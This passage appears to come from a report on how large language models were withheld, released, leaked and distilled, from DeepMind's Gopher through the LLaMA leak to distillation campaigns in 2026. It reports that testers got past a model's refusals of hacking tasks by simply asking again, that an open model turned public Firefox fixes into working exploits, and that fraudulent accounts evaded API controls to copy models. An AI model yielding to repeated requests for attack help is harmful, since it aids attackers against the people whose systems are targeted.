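DeepMind removed sexually explicit web pages from Gopher's training data but left in racist, sexist and otherwise abusive text for two reasons. A model trained without abusive text is bad at recognising it, and filters for toxic text also tend to remove harmless writing by and about minorities, which can introduce a new bias.

The results support the first reason. Rae and colleagues showed their models up to 20 labelled examples, then asked them to identify toxic comments. Gopher scored about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the smaller models did little better than guessing, or worse. Classifiers built for the job did much better, so training on toxic text was not enough to make Gopher a substitute for them.

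Google's Perspective classifier rated only 0.8% of sampled passages from Gopher's training data as more likely toxic than not. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, so that share would be about 2.4 billion tokens, though many of the flags may have been wrong.

Leaving this text in the training data makes a later release of the weights riskier. While DeepMind hosts the model, it can use a prompt, fine-tuning and filters to keep abuse out of the replies, but someone with the weights can remove all of these.

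Still, filtering out the abuse would have given the public limited protection, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model on abusive text, much as the Middlebury researchers had done with GPT-2. Private information is a more serious concern, because if a model has memorised somebody's address, its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. Training methods that limit such memorisation existed, but the largest language model researchers had trained from scratch with them had 340 million parameters, less than an eight-hundredth of Gopher's size.

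### What DeepMind published

DeepMind told other developers a great deal about how to build a model like Gopher. Rae and colleagues give the number of layers and their width, the learning rates and the batch sizes. They also describe how they chose the training text, including the rule that a web page must have between 50 and 100,000 words. About 48% of Gopher's training text came from their own collection of web pages and 27% from books. They trained small models on successive versions of the web collection to show that each round of cleaning helped.

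The paper also has a section on mistakes, which may have been the most useful part for a competitor. To save memory, DeepMind had stored Gopher's weights in a less precise number format. Many of the adjustments during training were then too small to register, so parts of the model stopped learning. The team solved this by keeping a second, more precise copy of the weights for the updates. Another memory-saving method worked on small models but became unstable at 7 billion parameters. Another laboratory could need months and a lot of computing to learn this independently.

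DeepMind did not release the weights, the dataset or the software that cleaned it. Solaiman counts training data among the components that help outsiders analyse a model's risks, and settings such as batch size among those that help them replicate it. DeepMind withheld the data and published the settings, so in these respects it helped outsiders replicate Gopher more than it helped them analyse its risks. However, it did publish extensive test results, covering 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best previous language model on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. Scale helped a lot with general knowledge and reading comprehension but little with mathematics and logic. DeepMind also published conversations that went badly, including one in which Gopher gave three wrong answers in a row and then replied that it had no doubts.

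On the same day DeepMind published a companion study of risks. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas:

| Area | An example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model works less well for some social groups |
| Information hazards | It reveals private details from its training data |
| Misinformation | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
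| Malicious uses | Someone uses it for personalised scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Users trust it too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | Some people cannot share in the benefits |

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" marks each risk as observed or anticipated and illustrates many of them with invented conversations. In one, an anxious user asks for help and the model claims to be a fully qualified therapist. The paper does not cover the benefits of language models, the harms of training them, or any risk that depends on abilities several years away.

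Kahn wrote that DeepMind was trying to inoculate itself against criticism with this study. That may be partly true, but the work began in autumn 2020, around the time DeepMind trained Gopher, so it was not a last-minute effort. Others could also use the study's list of risks without access to Gopher. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that collects risks from many earlier lists, started from a later version of DeepMind's list, partly because researchers had cited it so often.

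### Chinchilla and the value of secret weights

In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) presented Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size that beat it on almost every task. Chinchilla offered a test of how much DeepMind had protected by withholding Gopher.

They had asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing should divide it between a larger model and more training text. The number of calculations in training is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling the size of a model means halving the text. To find the best balance, they trained over 400 models and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. They fitted it with this formula:

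L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. For Gopher, the second term was small but the third was still large. This formula and two other methods indicated that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should roughly triple both. The usual advice until then, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, was to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

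Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| High-school reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |

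Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also passed the score that the forecasters had expected for June 2023, more than a year early. Besides its different balance of size and text, Chinchilla used a better training algorithm and the more precise copy of the weights that Gopher had lacked. But those two changes cannot explain why a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters did better, so the main conclusion still holds.

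Chinchilla's model card repeats that DeepMind would not make the model public. The company kept both sets of weights private but published the method for producing Chinchilla, the better model. Withholding the weights kept Gopher from people who could not train such a model themselves. If DeepMind had published them, a spammer or small propaganda outfit could have had them for free, although at four bytes per weight the file would have taken up about 1,120 gigabytes and needed very expensive hardware. Chinchilla's weights would have taken up 280 gigabytes, so they would have been useful to many more people and riskier to release.

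Withholding the weights did much less to hold back a company or government that could pay for a training run. After March 2022, such a developer could copy DeepMind's recipe and get a better model than Gopher for the same money. DeepMind itself had a better model less than four months after announcing Gopher. The recipe lasted longer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, though it adds that this minimises only the loss for a given training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheap to run. Some developers who used DeepMind's findings later published their own weights.

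Withholding a model still helps, because most people who might misuse one cannot train their own. But a developer that wants to slow down capable rivals would also have to keep its methods secret, and other researchers would then lose findings that save them money and energy. DeepMind's policy protected the public from Gopher for as long as nobody else released a comparable model.

### No outside misuse and no outside scrutiny

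Keeping Gopher inside the company worked very well against the kinds of misuse OpenAI was dealing with. Unless someone stole the model or an employee was dishonest, nobody could use it to write spam. DeepMind did not need application forms or a way to distinguish legitimate users, such as novelists, from bullies. Well-meaning members of the public also could not come to harm by following Gopher's advice.

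Because Gopher stayed inside the company, outsiders could not check DeepMind's work. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that only a few research groups and application developers have access to such models, so only a few people can assess the risks. They conclude that the companies training the models bear much of the responsibility. That is fair, but it means relying on a company to find faults in its own model, and it will naturally test for the ones it has thought of.

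The 152 tasks used to test Gopher mostly measured how much probability the model assigned to a given text or which of several answers it ranked highest. Rae and colleagues paid less attention to long passages that Gopher wrote itself, which are what a propagandist would want. Nobody outside DeepMind could repeat CSET's disinformation tests on Gopher to find out whether it was more persuasive than GPT-3. When DeepMind announced Gopher, it said that existing tests could not properly assess what happens when people believe a model's false statements, and that this required studying how people interact with language models. It was hard to do much of that research with a model the public could not use.

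DeepMind also learned nothing from customers. Its list of risks included scams and disinformation, but DeepMind could not tell from that list which harms would be common. OpenAI learned this only by running a service, which let some misuse reach the public before OpenAI stopped it.

DeepMind could have let a few vetted outside researchers use Gopher without opening it to the public, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. This would have allowed independent tests with little risk of misuse, though it would not have shown DeepMind how ordinary customers behave. DeepMind therefore had a much stronger case for keeping Gopher from the public than for keeping it from every outside researcher.

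DeepMind's caution may have been sincere, but withholding Gopher cost the company little at the time. DeepMind had a rich parent company, while OpenAI relied partly on revenue from its API, and this difference probably made full withholding easier. Secrecy also had a commercial benefit, since competitors could not train their own models on Gopher's answers.

### Google's models and the effect of ChatGPT

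Google handled its own language models similarly. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters, in May 2021 and PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022, but initially did not give the public access to either. Among the developers in Solaiman's survey, which covered 2018 to 2022, Google and DeepMind most often kept their systems fully closed, while OpenAI more often allowed limited access.

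In August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Google opened AI Test Kitchen, an app that let a limited number of people try LaMDA in narrow demonstrations, one of which kept the conversation on dogs. Such a tool is hard to abuse, like the narrow applications that OpenAI's reviewers had favoured. DeepMind continued to keep its models inside the company. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla that could look up evidence for its answers, but did not release it.

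Google began giving outsiders wider access to its language models within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 it offered selected developers an API for PaLM. The same month it opened Bard, a general chatbot running on a version of LaMDA, to people on a waitlist in the United States and Britain. In April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Google began selling API access to the new laboratory's Gemini models that December, and in February 2024 it published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models.

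Competition probably determined when Google opened its models, since it is unlikely that the safeguards happened to be ready just as a competitor became popular. Google had been working on safeguards throughout, and that work affected how it opened the models, with Bard released in stages, much as Rae and colleagues had recommended.

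## GPT-3-class models built and released by others

OpenAI could control who used GPT-3, but not what other developers built or how they released it. A spammer whose account OpenAI cancelled could switch to any other model that wrote about as well. In 2020 no such model existed outside a few companies, but by March 2023 people were running one on their own laptops. Five releases led up to that point.

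| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers Meta approved; no commercial use |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence that forbids some uses |
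| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Researchers Meta approved, until the files leaked |

### EleutherAI's free models

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who met online in 2020 and wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had rebuilt GPT-2 the year before and kept his copy private. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) compared the group's two largest models with the ones OpenAI was selling. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, the two largest being davinci and then Curie. It had not confirmed the sizes, but Black and colleagues estimated that Curie had 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without first seeing worked examples.

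| Test | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 68.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% | 75.2% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 51.8% | 53.5% | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| Harder school science questions | 34.0% | 38.0% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| Trivia | 17.0% | 25.9% | 19.6% | 40.9% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 21.6% | 68.0% | 7.6% | 58.0% |

GPT-J was about as good as Curie, OpenAI's second-best GPT-3 model, so Curie had a free substitute one year after the API opened. GPT-NeoX-20B usually fell between Curie and davinci, but it was far behind davinci on trivia. That gap may overstate how much protection API gating still provided, since a bot that posts slogans needs little general knowledge. A keen hobbyist could also run GPT-NeoX-20B on two high-end gaming cards.

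EleutherAI had hoped to train a model much larger than 20 billion parameters, but it lacked the computing power. It trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 1,830 hours on 96 processors provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. A model of GPT-3's size trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 5.5 times as many calculations, by the 6 × N × D rule (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). At the same pace, training it would have taken the same processors about 14 months.

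### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta had ten times as many processors and used them to train a deliberate copy of GPT-3. It let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could request the full OPT-175B, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that outsiders could reach the largest models only through paid APIs, if at all, and could not study how they worked. They also wanted to spare others from repeating the training, which they estimated had emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 for GPT-3.

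Their own tests illustrate the complaint. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading test through OpenAI's API. When GPT-3 did badly at recognising hate speech, they could not tell whether the cause was the model itself or a hidden safety control added by OpenAI. Black and colleagues could not afford to run all their tests on GPT-3.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tests and did worse on three. It handled direct instructions poorly and tended to repeat itself. It produced toxic text more often than davinci, probably because Meta had trained it on a lot of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. Meta considered the technology premature for commercial use. It added no safeguards because it wanted a faithful replica, so the approval process was the main protection against misuse of the full model.

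BigScience, an international research project that Hugging Face coordinated, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published the weights in July 2022 with no approval process. BLOOM's licence forbids people to use the model for medical advice, to spread falsehoods meant to harm others, or to post its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes the model on must include these restrictions. OpenAI had similar rules, but it could read the traffic and close accounts. BigScience could only sue, and only if it found out about a breach. A company with lawyers would probably respect such a licence, but an anonymous propagandist would have little reason to.

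BLOOM was cheap to run but took skill to set up. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier estimated that $240 would rent enough computing for a day to generate 150 million English words, an amount of text that would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. He thought a very good computer science graduate would need about three months to set it up. For $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages, a team could generate as much text in a year as 1% of all tweets. Most of the spammers OpenAI was dealing with could not afford that, though a government or a large company easily could.

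### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes. According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth as large. The 65-billion-parameter version scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case and for noncommercial use only.

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the model's files from other users' computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those people had already saved. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Stanford researchers soon used the smallest LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca. In July Meta stopped restricting its models to researchers and published Llama 2 under a licence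 that allowed most commercial use.

Application forms can work reasonably well for an API. A dishonest OpenAI customer can misuse one account until OpenAI closes it, whereas a dishonest researcher approved by Meta can give everyone permanent access to the model by sharing its files. The risk of a leak therefore grows with the number of people approved, even if nearly all of them are honest. If Meta approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the files on, the chance that all of them keep the files private is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

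Meta had used almost the same procedure for OPT-175B, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get it. He left leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. The difference with LLaMA was probably that more people wanted the files. OPT-175B needed several expensive processors and wrote no better than a model anyone could rent from OpenAI. LLaMA's smaller versions ran on ordinary hardware, and ChatGPT had just made millions of people curious about language models. If so, requiring people to apply for weights protects them best when few people could use them anyway.

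Nobody knows how much harm the leak of Meta's LLaMA did, because Meta cannot see what people do with their copies. Fifteen months after DeepMind announced Gopher, the leak ended the protection DeepMind had provided by keeping Gopher private.

### How long the gate on GPT-3 lasted

The delay depends on what counts as a comparable model. The months below run from 11 June 2020, when OpenAI opened the API.

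| Event | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher and keeps it private | December 2020 | 6 |
| Anyone can download GPT-J, roughly equal to Curie | June 2021 | 12 |
| Approved researchers can get OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can download BLOOM, which is as large as GPT-3 | July 2022 | 25 |
| Anyone can download LLaMA, which is better than GPT-3 | March 2023 | 33 |

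The first freely downloadable model of similar size thus came 25 months after GPT-3's launch. The first of similar quality is harder to date. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that BLOOM's developers found it better than OPT at every size, and Cottier considered OPT-175B about as good as GPT-3, with scores about 2% lower on average. By that generous standard, BLOOM matched GPT-3 in both size and quality, so the delay was 25 months for both. But Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022, 29 months after launch, no model clearly better than GPT-3 was freely downloadable. The closest candidate was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, which was probably better than GPT-3. If the model must be clearly better, the delay was 33 months and ended when such a model leaked.

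Other developers matched GPT-3's size before its quality because size is easier to copy. OpenAI had published GPT-3's dimensions, so a developer with enough processors could build a network of the same shape. Its quality depended on the training text and how much of it the developer used. BLOOM's developers divided its training among 46 human languages, which helped speakers of those languages but left less training for English. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, or about 77 per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed the value of longer training in March 2022, after Meta had finished OPT-175B and BLOOM's training had begun.

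Meta had already published an extreme case, a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Sparse models use only a small part of their network for each token. Black and colleagues judged that no public sparse model performed as well as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

For misuse, the delay in matching GPT-3's quality matters more, and a good small model is more worrying than a good large one. At four bytes per weight, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up 52 gigabytes, compared with 700 for GPT-3. The leak of LLaMA ended control over the capabilities GPT-3 had in 2020. But OpenAI had improved its models since then, ChatGPT was already three months old, and anyone who wanted the strongest model still had to accept OpenAI's terms.

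Both delays are much longer than the four to seven months Shevlane estimated for GPT-2. Cottier estimated the computing for GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, while Leahy's copy of GPT-2 needed about $43,000 worth.

### What sped replication up and what slowed it down

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He warned that many of his estimates were rough. For example, he estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost between $5 million and $33 million.

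Cottier found that computing was the main obstacle for other developers. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, it cost about 16 times as much as salaries on an average project. Expertise was the second obstacle, because a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, and few people had any. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, small company or independent group had built a GPT-3-class model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

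Computing was also getting cheaper. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of OpenAI's, largely because it used newer processors. Meta also needed a core team of only 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. An access control that relies on computing being expensive therefore weakens every year, even if the developer keeps its own secrets.

Cottier judged that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up replication, followed by companies donating computing and by free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the money and the engineers, but they had not known that such a model would be so useful. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a range of one to 18 months. The API, which OpenAI used to control access to GPT-3, probably added to the publicity,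 since every impressive product built on it advertised the model.

Withholding code and training settings delayed other groups by weeks or months, and mostly those with little money, whereas withholding the weights caused a delay of two years or more. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings of a GPT-3-class model reduces the computing needed to copy it by about 8%. Having the published settings saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of free training software delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only two weeks.

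Companies could also delay publishing their results. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months. He thought both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, which makes it more likely that safety played some part in DeepMind's decision. He believed the delays slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

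### Why EleutherAI published its models

EleutherAI said that it took AI safety extremely seriously and published its models for that reason. Its argument has two main parts.

The first argument for release is that some safety research requires the weights. Researchers who want to find out, for example, whether a model has learned to deceive people need to examine its internal calculations, which an API does not show. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only in large ones. Black and colleagues could cite research that earlier open releases had made possible, including measurements of how much training text a model memorises. Most researchers interested in such questions worked outside the few companies that had large models.

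EleutherAI also argued that bad actors would get such models anyway. It believed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because the only real secret was that the method worked. It noted that OpenAI had expected a lead of at most about six months. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm and could afford to build their own model. If so, an API would keep out people who would have done little damage. EleutherAI said that the fear of language models had many hallmarks of "security theatre", which cost large companies little while cheap troll farms carried on as before.

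The argument about research has held up well, and the problems that Meta and EleutherAI had with OpenAI's API support it. But it does not require publishing weights to everyone. OPT-175B reached at least hundreds of researchers and, as far as Cottier could tell, did not leak, although LLaMA's leak shows how easily such restricted sharing can fail.

The argument that others would inevitably build models like GPT-3 held for rich companies but for almost no one else. DeepMind had a better model within about seven months of the GPT-3 paper, close to OpenAI's estimate. EleutherAI had also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could. But its volunteers only reached 20 billion parameters, and the public waited at least two years for a model of GPT-3's size. Most of the misuse OpenAI found came from people who could not have trained a model themselves,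 such as sellers of dubious medicine. EleutherAI gave no evidence that such people did less than 1% of the harm.

Black and colleagues added that those who wanted to withhold language models never proposed to stop using the models themselves. They thought a company or government able to train such a model was far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. If so, that is a reason to watch companies and governments more closely. But giving individuals the same model does not reduce what a government can do with it, unless access also helps people defend themselves.

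EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. It was comfortable releasing models of GPT-3's class because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. When it published GPT-J, people had been using GPT-3 for a year through an API that OpenAI supervised, so the case for open release relied on experience with gated access.

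### What people built during the delay

People usually reply to the argument from inevitability that a delay is useful, even if everyone eventually gets the model, if people use the time to prepare. Zelikman made this argument about GPT-2. Whether it holds for GPT-3 depends on how people prepared between June 2020 and March 2023.

Most of the safeguards OpenAI built protected only its own service. Its application reviews, account monitoring and Moderation endpoint did not affect someone running LLaMA at home. The paper behind the endpoint was more widely useful, because other developers could follow it to build their own classifiers. OpenAI also trained models with human feedback to follow instructions and decline some requests. Other developers adopted this method, though people who download a model can remove its refusals.

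Tools for recognising machine-written text would have helped against every model, including leaked ones, but they worked poorly. In January 2023, about a month before the LLaMA leak, OpenAI released a detector that by the company's own account caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it half a year later because it was not accurate enough.

Researchers came to understand the problem better through DeepMind's survey of risks and the studies of propaganda written by GPT-3. A report that OpenAI staff helped to write also set out possible defences against automated influence operations, but it came out in January 2023, leaving very little time to act on its suggestions before LLaMA leaked.

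Nobody had listed the defences to finish before a comparable model became public, and nobody knew how long they had. The delay still had some value because, for up to 33 months, OpenAI could cut off the misusers it caught, and they had no equally good free alternative. But much of the time available for building defences outside OpenAI was wasted.

### The gap in 2026

Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The leaders are Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen). In the United States, Amazon took the lead in December 2026 with Ergo. Some developers publish the weights of some models and gate others. The research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, as was Meta's Muse Spark when it came out in April 2026.

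Several groups measure how far these models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a similar index to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking skills, which are especially dangerous without monitoring.

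| Study | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |

The gap has therefore shrunk from two or three years to between three and seven months. It is unclear whether it is still shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed in its tests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives an average general lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in May 2026.

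These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, because benchmarks miss some of their strengths. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, yet significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The figures also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private.

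The models in AISI's study offered little resistance to misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again. A long simulated attack on a company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. People gave EleutherAI the same reply, but the lag then was a few years rather than a few months. Repairs can take a good part of those few months. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

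Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

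## Alpaca: copying a model through its API

EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had to find the computing power to train large models from scratch. Distillation is a cheaper way to improve a model. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains another model, called the student, on the pairs. With enough examples, the student answers new prompts much as the teacher would, even if the developer has never had the teacher's weights.

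Distillation is often harmless. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) points out that Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, adds that academics commonly distil other companies' models, and that people mostly accept this unless the result competes with the original. Companies object when a competitor uses their API to copy their model. In March 2023, ten days after LLaMA leaked, researchers at Stanford showed that they could copy a gated model's behaviour for little money.

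### A $600 imitation

LLaMA wrote fluently but often failed to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained it to follow them using outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model that followed instructions well.

The Alpaca team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They showed text-davinci-003 some of these as examples and had it write more, until they had 52,000 different instructions with answers. The API calls cost less than $500, or less than a cent per example. The team then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on the results, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. These figures exclude the much larger cost of training LLaMA itself, which Meta had already paid.

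The five student authors ran a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 on tasks that included writing emails and social media posts. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had built Alpaca. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

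OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from developing models that compete with its own. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research, along with LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. The ban therefore influenced how they let others use Alpaca, but it did not prevent them from making it. OpenAI could see a paying customer's requests, but not what the customer would do with the answers. The team then published the examples and the training recipe, so other people could repeat the work without an OpenAI account, even if OpenAI had closed Stanford's.

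The team also put a demonstration of Alpaca online. They screened its output with OpenAI's moderation tool and added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps software recognise the model's text. They later took the demonstration down because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. They had no such control over copies that others trained from the recipe, as they acknowledged when they released it.

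### Copying style without knowledge

Alpaca and similar projects led many people to think that closed models would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. The models had between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

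"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used general conversations gathered without OpenAI's API, so no check on API customers could have prevented their collection. The data included about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats, 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes worse, and training on more conversations did not help.

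Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower imitation. They used ChatGPT to generate 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about Wikipedia topics, and trained LLaMA only on those. ChatGPT scored 31 on the test.

| Base model | Before imitation | After training on general conversations | After training on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
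| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Copying one skill is much easier than copying a whole model. The larger LLaMA started 11 points behind ChatGPT. It gained seven points when trained on the right kind of question, but lost five when trained on general conversations.

Style was easy to copy. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while an imitation model trained on 150 million tokens used one 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt twice, the figure was 83%. In one example, an imitation model explained a technical term with the same neat structure as ChatGPT, but nearly everything in the explanation was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors, and so could the students who judged Alpaca.

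Gudibande and colleagues think that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. ChatGPT had much more knowledge than LLaMA, and the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. They concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation. But they warned that if two developers have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's model without paying people to write training examples.

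### Copying on a much larger scale

By 2026 the companies accused of distillation had strong base models of their own, so the weak base models that had limited the 2023 imitations were less of a problem for them. Model outputs had also become more useful for training, because newer models write out their reasoning before they answer and carry out long programming tasks. A student model can learn from these outputs how to work through a problem, not just what the answer looks like. Developers can also have the teacher model grade the student's work, which Gudibande and colleagues had mentioned but not tried.

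OpenAI began complaining publicly about distillation in early 2025. In February 2026 it told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, and it redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

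Anthropic gave much higher numbers that September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

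Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, collecting as many examples as the Alpaca team did would take about 25 minutes. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already described the campaign in a June letter to lawmakers, and counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Unless that count missed a lot of traffic, more than 120 million exchanges took place after 5 June, so discovering the campaign did not quickly stop it.

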